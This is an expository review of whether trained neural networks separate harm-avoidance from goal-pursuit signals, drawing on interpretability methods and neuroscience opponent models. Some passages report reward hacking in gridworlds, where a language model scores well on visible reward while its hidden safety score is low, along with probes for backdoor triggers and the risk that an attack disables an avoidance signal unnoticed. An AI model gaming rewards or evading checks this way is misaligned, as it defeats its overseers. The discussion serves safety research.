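# Separate representations of harm avoidance and goal pursuit in trained neural networks

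## What the question asks and how networks are examined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. The designer adds up the good and bad things that happen in each step, so the agent receives only their sum. The question is whether a neural network trained on that sum learns separate internal representations of what to avoid and what to pursue.

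In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one lava square. Reaching the goal earns +1, stepping into the lava earns −1, and either event ends the episode. If neither happens within fifty steps, the episode ends with zero. The experimenters recorded separately how often the agent reached the goal and how often it ended in the lava, but they trained it only on the total reward. On new grids, they counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as an unacceptable one.

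Some vocabulary. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each possible move in each situation. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with delayed rewards counting for less: each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the return the agent can expect from there,

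$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\,\right],$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, $r_2$ for the one after, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal that the agent is certain to reach on its third step is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ now. Many agents have a network, the critic, whose whole job is to estimate this quantity.

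A square from which the agent reaches the goal half the time and the lava half the time, after equally many steps, has a value of zero. So does a square from which the agent always runs out of time. The two squares are equally good for an agent that maximises expected return, but anyone worried about lava would want to tell them apart, and the value alone isn't enough to do that. A network that represents good and bad only as two ends of one direction (single-axis coding) loses the distinction. If the network instead represents them as two quantities that can be high or low independently (two-channel coding), both are high for the risky square and low for the square where time runs out.

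### Three grades of separation

"Separate" can mean several things here. The weakest claim is that the network has separate detectors, so that some activity tracks the lava and other activity tracks the goal. A stronger claim is that the network evaluates good and bad outcomes separately, with one signal for how bad things are about to get and another for how good, regardless of whether the bad thing is lava, an enemy or a cliff edge. The strongest claim is that the signal for bad outcomes affects the choice of move through its own path, so that cutting the path would leave goal-seeking intact.

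Separate detectors are common, as one would expect, because an agent that walks towards one kind of square and around another has to tell the two apart. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found a clear goal detector in an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, they picked out by eye eleven of 128 channels (grids of numbers laid out roughly like the maze) that lit up where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those channels with values recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding spot in the maze.

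That is good evidence that the agent acts on a representation of where its goal is. It doesn't show whether the agent evaluates goals and harms separately, because the maze contains nothing to avoid. Even in a maze with traps, a network could detect cheese and traps in different channels, add the two into one estimate of value a layer later, and act on the sum. A network that evaluated them separately could still merge the two signals just before choosing an action. The opponent models of neuroscience, in which a reward system and a punishment system push behaviour in opposite directions, require separate evaluation and separate routes to action, so finding a lava detector in a network is not enough to confirm them.

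Valence and arousal can also be confounded at the level of evaluation. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) propose that alignment research should model valence, the positive or negative character of a state, which they tie to approaching the pleasant and avoiding the unpleasant. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a model based on worms, but no measurements from trained networks. They distinguish valence from arousal and criticize computational models for repeatedly conflating the two. An animal fleeing a predator is aroused and in a bad state, while one resting contentedly is calm and in a good state. A network signal that rises near lava might likewise represent danger, or only that something important is close. If it rises equally near the goal, it probably isn't an avoidance signal.

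### Three meanings of harm

For a game-playing agent, harm usually means a loss of its own return. Lava, for example, is bad only because it takes away a point.

Harm to other people need not affect the agent's return at all. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small grids in which an agent can do harm without losing reward. Alongside the reward that the agent receives, each grid has a hidden performance score for what the designers actually want. In one grid, taking a shortcut across a certain tile loses the agent 30 points of reward if a supervisor is present and none if the supervisor is away, but the hidden score drops by 30 either way. In another, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it can never be moved back. This lowers the hidden score by 10 and doesn't change the reward. Training on reward therefore gives the agent a reason to represent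 the tile as bad while the supervisor watches, but no reason to represent the cornered box as bad.

Recent language models show the same gap. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran these grids as text and found that in the supervisor grid GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap. These results show how far an agent's reward can diverge from the designer's standard, but they don't show a model knowingly accepting a harm, because the prompts explained neither the goals nor the safety rules. A model can also get a good hidden score for the wrong reason. In a grid about being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored nearly perfectly, as a safely interruptible agent would, because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it.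 Its written reasoning contained no notion of interruption. Cases like this are a reason to examine the inside of the network as well as the score.

In work on chatbots, "harmful" mostly means that a request breaks the developer's rules, as a request for bomb-making instructions does. Harm in this sense is a property of a text, and the model loses nothing within the conversation by answering. The rules overlap only partly with what would hurt someone.

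Evidence about one of these may not carry over to another. If a language model has a clean internal direction for rule-breaking requests, that direction could be the counterpart of a lava detector and have no bearing on how the model represents outcomes that are bad for its own return. Developers teach refusal with examples collected for that purpose, so the refusal direction that researchers find in chat models could be separate because its training data were separate. A separation with that origin would be weak evidence about how a network handles a single reward in which good and bad are already mixed. An agent with an excellent avoidance signal for lava may also have nothing comparable for a broken vase.

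### Reading and changing a network

For every input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, its activations. For the lava agent, one layer might turn each picture of the grid into 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 256 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies, such as how close the lava is. Researchers work on the assumption that properties line up along straight directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of these methods, calls this a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

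Of the methods for finding a direction, the difference of means takes the least computation. Researchers average the activations over pictures with lava next to the agent, average them over matching pictures without it, and subtract the second average from the first. If the two sets of pictures differ in other ways, the direction will reflect those differences too.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the activations. For example, it might use the 256 activation values to predict whether there is lava within two squares. The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space.

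Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the network runs, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, researchers can add the lava direction on a grid with no lava and watch whether the agent swerves.

Ablation takes something out. To remove a direction, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it,

$$h' = h - \frac{h^{\top} v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v,$$

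and checks whether the agent now walks into lava it used to avoid. Researchers also ablate whole components, such as a channel.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders when they don't know in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which may be non-zero at a time. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it. One feature might respond only to lava on the left, for example. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the random seed changes, and that a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed its role. In the usual designs a feature can be zero or positive but never negative, so a single axis from bad to good would tend to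 appear as two features, one for each end. Finding one feature for danger and another for reward is therefore no evidence of two-channel coding.

Researchers can also edit the input and leave the network unchanged. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this with the critic of an agent in Crafter, a survival game. It changes one thing in a scene, holds the rest fixed, and records how the value estimate changes. The agent's inventory affected the estimate a lot, apparently as a measure of progress. Adding lava to a scene would similarly show how much it lowers the estimate, but not whether the critic computed that reduction separately.

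### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can read a property that the network never uses. Suppose a layer copies the lava's position into a few spare units, but every connection out of those units has weight zero. A probe on that layer will locate the lava perfectly, but those units won't help the agent avoid it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that by design plays no part in the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early probing work largely assumed that networks use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's result as a hypothesis and then testing it by intervening.

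As a remedy, Geiger and colleagues propose swapping activations between two inputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks some location in it holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces that location's activations with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Mini and colleagues did much the same with the cheese.

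A probe may also have learned the wrong property. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to spot malicious requests in several language models and got above 98 percent accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets. On malicious requests from other datasets, accuracy fell below 50 percent in every case and to about zero in some. They also rewrote malicious requests to make the content harmless but keep the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged most of the harmless versions because they had largely learned phrasing and trigger words.

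Even when a probe reads the right information, it may not be useful for controlling the network. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, and found an informative probe in each. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had the expected selective effect. In the understanding pathway of BAGEL it had no such effect, and removing sixteen dimensions did damage that wasn't selective either, which suggests that the information was entangled with general ability. Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the scores used to identify promising features were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effects of steering with them, and had the opposite sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases,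 depending on the setting. Labelling may be part of the problem, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that with better-chosen labels such features steer about as well as a light form of fine-tuning.

Interventions also need care. If the agent still avoids lava after an ablation, the network may hold the information in more than one place, just as the maze agent had cheese-seeking machinery beyond the eleven channels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents high-stakes situations. The property was easiest to read at layer 20 of 32, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. On conversations unlike the training data, steering at those layers moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of the stakes by more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes cases, but its written replies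 barely changed, going from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. On data like the training set, the replies did shift. An experiment can therefore alter what looks like an evaluation without altering action, so anyone making a claim about avoidance has to specify which of the two they measured.

### Why the answer matters for safety

If a network has a separate avoidance signal, people could monitor it. A probe may be enough for this, even without proof that the network uses what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe probes on models deliberately given a hidden bad behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The probes distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even without examples of the trigger in their training data. A monitor on an avoidance signal could raise an alarm when the signal rises, or when it stays flat near a known hazard.

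Engineers might also be able to strengthen a separate harm signal on its own, making an agent more careful without weakening its pursuit of its goal. They couldn't do this if the network represented harm and goals on a single axis from good to bad, because pushing the activations towards "bad" would lower the value assigned to everything, including the goal.

The drawback of separate signals is that later training or a deliberate attack could disable avoidance without reducing the agent's skill at reaching goals. The average reward might barely change, and in a grid like the one with the absent supervisor it could even rise, because the forbidden shortcut is faster. If good and bad shared one axis, the same damage would probably harm the agent's task performance enough for someone to notice.

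## Opposing reward and punishment systems in the brain

Neurons can't fire at negative rates, which makes it hard for them to represent good and bad on a single scale. A cell that fires faster for good news could pause for bad news. But the midbrain cells that release dopamine, which many neuroscientists regard as the brain's main reward signal, fire so slowly at rest that a pause is hard to notice. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, noted that nobody had shown that the rest of the brain could detect such pauses. Theorists therefore often propose two populations of cells, one active when things go better than some baseline and the other when they go worse. The two are opponents if they inhibit each other or push the same output in opposite directions.

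If one of two opposed populations of neurons always falls silent when the other fires, together they encode a single signed number, not two separate quantities. The test for two-channel coding in any opponent model is whether both quantities can be high at once.

### A fast reaction and a slow one

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, started from a pattern in how emotional reactions rise and fade. In one set of experiments, dogs in a harness received ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks, heart rate in some dogs rose by 150 beats a minute. When the shock stopped, heart rate fell below normal within five seconds, often by 20 to 30 beats a minute, and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shock barely raised heart rate, but the drop afterwards was sometimes more than 50 beats a minute and lasted two to five minutes.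 The dogs also crept about warily after early sessions, but rushed around wagging their tails after later ones.

Similarly, novice parachutists are terrified in the air and stunned on the ground. Veterans are only tense in the air, and after landing they feel exhilarated, sometimes for hours. Opiates reverse the order, with pleasure first and misery afterwards. With repeated use, the pleasure fades and the misery deepens.

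The model has two variables. A primary process $a$ switches on and off with the stimulus. An opponent process $b$, of the opposite sign, builds up slowly, outlasts the stimulus and grows stronger with repetition. The emotional state at any moment is $a - b$. Suppose every shock produces $a = 10$. If $b$ has reached 2 by the end of an early shock, the dog's state changes from 8 units bad to 2 units good when the shock stops. Once repetition has raised $b$ to 7, the state changes from 3 units bad to 7 units good. The model also predicts that $b$ weakens with disuse. Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, lists the effects as contrast, tolerance and withdrawal.

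The curves fit, but they are weak evidence for a second system. A single process that slowly adapts to the stimulus would also produce a fading reaction and a rebound, and Stephen Grossberg proposed such a mechanism. The opponent process serves to return the animal to neutral. It is pleasant after a shock and unpleasant after a drug, so it isn't a punishment system.

### Approach, escape and conflict

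The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed standing systems for reward and punishment, and he divided the aversive side in two. *Approach and Avoidance Behaviour* (Corr, 2013) describes the revised theory, in which a behavioural approach system responds to appetitive stimuli such as food, a fight-flight-freeze system responds to aversive stimuli such as predators, and a behavioural inhibition system responds to conflict between goals. Running from an aggressive dog involves only the fight-flight-freeze system. Someone sitting tensely in a dentist's chair, who wants the tooth repaired but dreads the drill, has conflicting goals, so the inhibition system makes them approach slowly and cautiously rather than flee.

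The variables are the activation levels of the three systems. When reward and punishment clearly differ in strength, the weaker is subtracted from the stronger, so a hungry rat might run a little more slowly towards food if it also expects a weak shock. When they are about equal and pull in opposite directions, the inhibition system also suppresses behavior.

This predicts that anti-anxiety drugs should release behaviour that conflict is suppressing, but have little effect on plain escape or simple subtraction. According to Corr, the drug evidence fits this prediction, and drugs against panic affect the fight-flight-freeze system instead. He admits that the argument was once nearly circular, because Gray had defined what activates the inhibition system partly by what anti-anxiety drugs did. The argument became less circular when a newer class of drugs, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors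 (SSRIs), also proved to reduce anxiety and act on the same brain structures.

Gray's conflict detector needs two-channel coding, with the strength of the attraction and the strength of the threat represented separately, because the two sum to nearly zero in the cases it must detect.

### Dopamine against serotonin

Models of learning in the brain are built on the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. In the notation of Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, it is

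$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

the reward that arrived plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Dopamine cells fire in short bursts when this number is positive and pause when it is negative.

Daw and colleagues asked what serotonin would do if it were dopamine's opponent. They dropped the discount factor and measured reward against its long-run average $\bar r$:

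$$\delta(t) = r(t) - \bar r(t) + V(t+1) - V(t), \qquad \bar r(t) = \omega\, r(t) + (1-\omega)\,\bar r(t-1),$$

where $\omega$ sets how quickly the average moves. Food is better news in a barren place than where it turns up constantly. They proposed that the slow background level of serotonin tracks $\bar r$, while bursts of dopamine carry the rest. This reproduces Solomon and Corbit's curve. When rewards begin, $\bar r$ is near zero and the error is large. It shrinks as $\bar r$ catches up, and when the rewards stop, the leftover $\bar r$ makes it negative for a while.

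To include punishment $a(t)$, they treated it as negative reward. The fast part of the error becomes $\delta_p = r - a + V(t+1) - V(t)$, and the two chemicals share it:

$$\text{dopamine} = \alpha[\delta_p]^+ - (1-\alpha)[\delta_p]^- + \bar a,$$
$$\text{serotonin} = \alpha[\delta_p]^- - (1-\alpha)[\delta_p]^+ + \bar r.$$

Here $[\delta_p]^+$ is the size of the error when it is positive and zero otherwise, $[\delta_p]^-$ is its size when it is negative and zero otherwise, and $\bar a$ is the average rate of punishment. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.8$ and both averages are zero. If an expected reward of 1 doesn't arrive, $\delta_p = -1$, so dopamine falls to −0.2 and serotonin rises to 0.8. Subtracting serotonin from dopamine recovers the full error of −1.

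Perhaps counterintuitively, the slow terms make background serotonin high where rewards are frequent and background dopamine high where punishments are frequent. Daw and colleagues gave dopamine this second role partly because its levels, measured over minutes, rose after foot shocks. They called the proposed serotonin bursts speculative, with only a few hints of them in the recordings of the time.

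In this model the fast signals can't both be high, because the model combines rewards and punishments into one number before splitting it by sign. Once an animal has learned that a cue means even odds of reward and punishment, like the risky square in the lava grid, the cue sets off no burst of either chemical. The slow signals can both be high, in a place with plenty of food and plenty of shocks. So the model tracks reward and punishment separately only over longer periods, whereas MaxPain, a later artificial agent, learns about them separately throughout.

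In a rival account of the slow signals, described by Lan and Browning, Niv and colleagues propose that background dopamine tracks average reward. They reason that acting slowly forfeits more reward when rewards are plentiful, so a signal of average reward should make animals act faster, as dopamine does.

### Go and no-go weights

Collins and Frank's opponent actor learning model puts the opposition in how the brain chooses. It is a simplified model of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine signal. As *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* explains, striatal cells with D1 dopamine receptors promote movement through a "direct" pathway, and cells with D2 receptors suppress it through an "indirect" one. For each action the model keeps a go weight $G$ for the D1 cells and a no-go weight $N$ for the D2 cells. A single critic learns the action's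 expected reward $V$. After each outcome,

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha_c\,\delta,$$
$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha\, G\,\delta, \qquad N \leftarrow N - \alpha\, N\,\delta.$$

Suppose $V = 0$, $G = N = 1$, $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The action brings a reward of 1, so $\delta = 1$, and the new values are $V = 0.5$, $G = 1.2$ and $N = 0.8$. Next time the same action brings a punishment of 1. Now $\delta = -1 - 0.5 = -1.5$, which gives

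$$G = 1.2 - 0.2 \times 1.2 \times 1.5 = 0.84, \qquad N = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.04,$$

and $V$ falls to −0.25. The punishment counts for more because the critic had come to expect a reward.

The choice rule, as *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty* gives it, makes the probability of an action proportional to

$$\exp(\beta_G G - \beta_N N),$$

where $\beta_G$ and $\beta_N$ set how much each weight counts. With both at 1 and an untried alternative at $G = N = 1$, the probability of choosing the action goes from 50 percent to 60 percent after the reward and to 45 percent after the punishment.

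In the model, more dopamine at the moment of choice raises $\beta_G$ relative to $\beta_N$. When the two $\beta$s are equal, an option with large benefits and drawbacks ($G = N = 2$) ties with a modest one ($G = N = 1$). With less dopamine, for example $\beta_G = 0.8$ and $\beta_N = 1.2$, the first option scores −0.8 and the modest one −0.4, so the modest one wins. According to *A Dual Role Hypothesis of the Cortico-Basal-Ganglia Pathways*, this explains why animals that have lost dopamine switch from options with large benefits and drawbacks to options with small ones. The model also accounts for the finding that stimulating direct-pathway cells produces an appetitive response and stimulating indirect-pathway cells an aversive one.

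The two weights affect action through separate routes, but the same error trains both. Whatever raises $G$ lowers $N$, and $N$ grows after a disappointing reward just as it does after a painful outcome. When an action always brings first a cost and then a payoff, the critic settles between the two, so the errors alternate between about $-x$ and $+x$. Each pair of errors multiplies both weights by $(1-\alpha x)(1+\alpha x) = 1 - \alpha^2x^2$, which is less than 1. Both weights therefore shrink towards zero, even though the action has a real cost and a real benefit. *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* found this shrinkage in simulation. It also proposes a different learning rule that would give two-channel coding in certain conditions, with $G$ settling at the size of the payoff and $N$ at the size of the cost.

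### Avoidance and relief

A rat can learn to jump over a barrier when it hears a tone that has always come before a shock. If it jumps, no shock comes, and with practice it jumps every time. It is unclear what rewards the jump, because nothing happens to the rat when the shock is avoided, and learning from reward seems to require an event.

The two-factor answer goes back to the learning theorist O. H. Mowrer. First, pairing with the shock makes the tone itself aversive. Then any action that gets the animal away from the tone brings relief, and relief works as a reward. In terms of prediction errors, suppose a shock of −1 follows the tone eight times in ten, so the tone has a value of −0.8. The safe side of the barrier has a value of 0. Jumping across then gives

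$$\delta = 0 + 0 - (-0.8) = +0.8,$$

the same error as an unexpected reward of 0.8. The relief fades as the rat gets better at avoiding, because the tone no longer predicts a shock. An animal that keeps a separate estimate for each action can go on jumping anyway, since nothing has corrected its low estimate for staying put.

Several findings support the idea that relief draws on the reward system. Animals will work to produce a signal that no shock is coming, and Daw and colleagues' model predicts that such a signal activates dopamine cells. In *Positive and negative reinforcement activate human auditory cortex*, a brain-imaging study, several regions responded similarly when people won money and when they avoided losing it. But the winning and losing trials came in separate sessions. Keeping one's money is the best possible outcome in a session where people can only lose, so the regions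 may have responded to how good each outcome was compared with the others in its session.

If this account is right, active avoidance depends on both systems, because one makes the tone frightening and the other makes escape rewarding. An animal that stops avoiding shocks may therefore have lost its fear of the tone or its ability to learn from relief.

### What drugs show

Drugs that change dopamine or serotonin allow direct tests in people. Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) pooled 68 dopamine and 39 serotonin studies, all placebo-controlled and in healthy volunteers, in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*. They expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. They reversed the sign for drugs that block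 dopamine or serotonin, so the numbers below are effects of raising either chemical. Brackets hold 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Behaviour | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward processing overall | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.36) |
| Punishment processing overall | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.13) | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.49) |
| Reward learning or sensitivity | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | no clear effect |
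| Punishment learning or sensitivity | no clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Vigour in pursuing reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | no clear effect |
| Discounting of delayed or effortful rewards | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
| Automatic inhibition under threat | no clear effect | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.53), six within-subject studies only |

The learning rows suggest a division of labour, with dopamine affecting learning from reward and serotonin affecting learning from punishment. Opponency also requires that raising serotonin should weaken reward processing, but the estimate of 0.02 has an interval so wide that it hardly tests this prediction. In the discounting row, the two chemicals act in the same direction, both making people more willing to wait or work for a larger reward. Dopamine may do this by making the reward seem larger and serotonin by making the wait or effort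 seem smaller, but this can't be determined from these data.

Some of the estimates are not robust. Low doses of certain dopamine drugs are thought to reverse the drugs' usual effect, and Mkrtchian and colleagues coded them that way. When they used the standard classification instead, their conclusions about dopamine changed for overall reward, reward learning and discounting. They also found signs of publication bias in the overall dopamine result for reward. The overall serotonin results varied widely between studies, and removing outliers raised serotonin's effect on punishment to 0.32, with an interval that excluded zero.

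A further difficulty is that most tasks tie reward to acting and punishment to holding back. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013), in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, varied the action and the outcome independently. Their 90 volunteers learned by trial and error whether to press a button or hold still for each of four pictures. Pressing won money for one picture and prevented a loss for another, while holding still won money for the third and prevented a loss for the fourth. On placebo, people got 96 percent right when they had to press to win and 78 percent when they had to press to avoid losing. When they had to hold still, they got 54 percent right to win and 86 percent to avoid losing. People tend to act when they could win a reward and hold still when they could suffer a loss, even when this costs them money.

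Levodopa, which raises dopamine, weakened the tendency to press to win and hold still to avoid a loss. Accuracy rose to 65 percent for holding still to win and to 84 percent for pressing to avoid a loss. If dopamine simply promoted action for reward, levodopa should have strengthened the tendency instead. Citalopram, an SSRI, made people readier to press both to win and to avoid a loss. Guitart-Masip and colleagues therefore called the effects differential but not opponent, meaning that the drugs had different effects but did not push the same process in opposite directions. One reservation is that a single dose of citalopram may lower serotonin in parts of the brain before longer use raises it.

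In *Serotonin modulates asymmetric learning from reward and punishment in healthy human volunteers*, Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2022) gave 66 people citalopram or placebo for a week. In a gambling game on the seventh day, the citalopram group learned faster from losses and more slowly from wins than the placebo group, as opponency predicts. They found no significant effect after the first dose, but the difference between the first and seventh days wasn't significant either, so it is unclear whether the longer treatment mattered. Taking a gamble was always the active choice and declining it the passive one, so this game, unlike the button task, couldn't separate punishment from inhibition.

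### Recordings from single cells

Recordings from serotonin cells fit less well with the idea that serotonin signals punishment. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015), in *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, made serotonin cells in mice sensitive to light to identify them with certainty. The mice learned that one smell predicted water, another a puff of air in the face, and another nothing. Of 29 serotonin cells, 22 fired more in response to the air puff and 6 fired less. But 15 also fired more in response to the smell that predicted water, and cells that responded strongly to that smell tended to respond strongly to the puff.

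Cohen and colleagues' recordings also gave little support to the slow signals in Daw and colleagues' model. Between trials, 12 of the 29 serotonin cells fired at different rates depending on whether the mouse was in a run of water trials or a run of air puffs, and the difference lasted for minutes, but 7 of them fired faster during the water trials and 5 during the air puffs. None of the 28 dopamine cells recorded for comparison showed such a difference. This counts equally against the idea that background dopamine measures average punishment and Niv and colleagues' proposal that it measures average reward. Cohen and colleagues recorded from only one of the two main groups of serotonin cells, so cells in the other group might oppose dopamine more consistently.

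Better evidence that dopamine and serotonin oppose each other comes from studying the brain areas where they act. The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning* describes experiments by Robert Malenka's group on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for reward. Mice learned faster when the researchers used light to boost dopamine signalling there while reducing serotonin signalling. So the two chemicals can have opposite effects on reward learning, even though many serotonin cells fire for rewards. The experiments don't show that serotonin signals punishment, since a chemical can slow reward learning without doing that.

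In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet and colleagues (2025) studied D1 and D2 cells, the two cell types in Collins and Frank's model, in mice that had learned to link smells to rewards of varying size. The D1 cells mainly represented the upper end of the range of possible rewards, and the D2 cells the lower end. Representing both ends makes it possible to distinguish a gamble from a certain reward with the same average, which a single value can't do. The bad outcomes in this study were small rewards or none at all, so it doesn't show whether D2 cells would represent pain in the same way.

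### Valence, salience and mutual inhibition

In brain scans and single-cell recordings, a region that responds to a shock might be tracking valence, or only salience, meaning how much the event matters or grabs attention. A network signal that rises near lava is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing responses to shocks and money with responses to a neutral event. Relative to the neutral event, a region that tracks badness should respond more to the shock and less to the money, while a region that tracks salience should respond more to both. Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, point out that few studies had looked at behaviour that depends on both kinds of outcome.

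Cohen and colleagues made this comparison with their neutral smell. As a group, the serotonin cells responded most strongly to the smell that predicted water, less to the neutral smell, and least to the smell that predicted an air puff. This response pattern signals valence, but with the opposite sign from what the punishment theory predicts.

Scans are also limited because each measurement averages over many cells. If half the cells in a region prefer rewards and half prefer punishments, the region as a whole will respond to both and appear to track salience. Tye (2018), in *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing*, describes such mixtures in the amygdala, a region central to emotional learning. Tye also notes that moving the stimulation site a short distance within the nucleus accumbens can change the effect from positive to negative.

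Two systems can respond in opposite ways without inhibiting each other. One region might respond to money and another to shock only because they receive different inputs. In the extreme case, which Tye calls labelled lines, separate paths run from good and bad stimuli to approach and avoidance, with no contact between them. The pathways for sweet and bitter tastes come close to this for part of their route through the brain. Such a system is fast and robust, but it can't weigh a reward against a threat.

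To test whether the reward and punishment systems interact, researchers have to present reward and punishment together. Kim and Anderson (2020), in *The effect of concurrent reward on aversive information processing in the brain*, scanned people's brains while giving them shocks, with or without money at the same moment. If money reduces the brain's response to the shock, the two systems interact somewhere, though the reduction could come from distraction as well as inhibition. To establish inhibition, researchers need to silence or stimulate one population of neurons and observe the other. Daw and colleagues reviewed a good deal of evidence that serotonin suppresses dopamine, but much less for the reverse, and in some experiments more serotonin in the nucleus accumbens led to more dopamine. Barberini, Morrison and colleagues (2012), in *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive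 Neural Circuits*, found that the relation between appetitive and aversive signals in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, shifts over time, so the relationship between the two systems may not be fixed.

The brain seems to process some information about good and bad in partly distinct systems that interact. The best evidence is that some drugs affect hesitation without affecting escape, and that striatal cells represent opposite ends of a range of rewards. The evidence doesn't support matching dopamine to good and serotonin to bad. Many serotonin cells respond to both, and avoiding harm probably depends on the reward system too, because animals learn to do it partly from the relief that follows.

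## One reward signal or two: theory and agents built with separate channels

Whether an outcome counts as a punishment depends partly on where the designer puts zero. Suppose a task never ends and the designer adds the same constant $c$ to every reward. The agent then collects an extra $c$ on this step, an extra $c$ on the next one, discounted to $\gamma c$, and so on forever:

$$V_{\text{new}}^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) + c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = V^{\pi}(s) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

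Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every state's value by $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so the best policy stays the best. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) gives the same geometric series for optimal values. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, all values rise by 10. Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 become +2, +1 and 0, so the task no longer contains a punishment, but the agent should behave exactly as before. The shift can still slow learning, because a network whose estimates start near zero first has to learn the large constant that all states share.

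A claim that a network represents punishment separately therefore needs a baseline below which an outcome counts as punishment. One candidate is the long-run average reward, which Daw and colleagues used in their model of dopamine and serotonin. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward also raises this average by $c$, so the same outcomes stay below it.

### When episodes can end

When an episode can end, the agent collects the added constant $c$ only until it does. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, shows that without discounting, the constant adds $T \cdot c$ to the return of an episode of $T$ steps. A positive constant therefore favors longer episodes, so an agent in a maze might do best by never leaving it.

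Adding 1 to every reward in the lava grid raises the reward for an ordinary step to 1 and for the goal to 2. An agent that reaches the goal on its third step then collects 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 before discounting, while one that wanders until the fifty-step limit collects 50. Subtracting 1 instead makes the rewards −1 for an ordinary step, 0 for the goal and −2 for lava. If the lava is next to the agent and the goal is six steps away, walking to the goal gives a total of −5, so the best move is into the lava.

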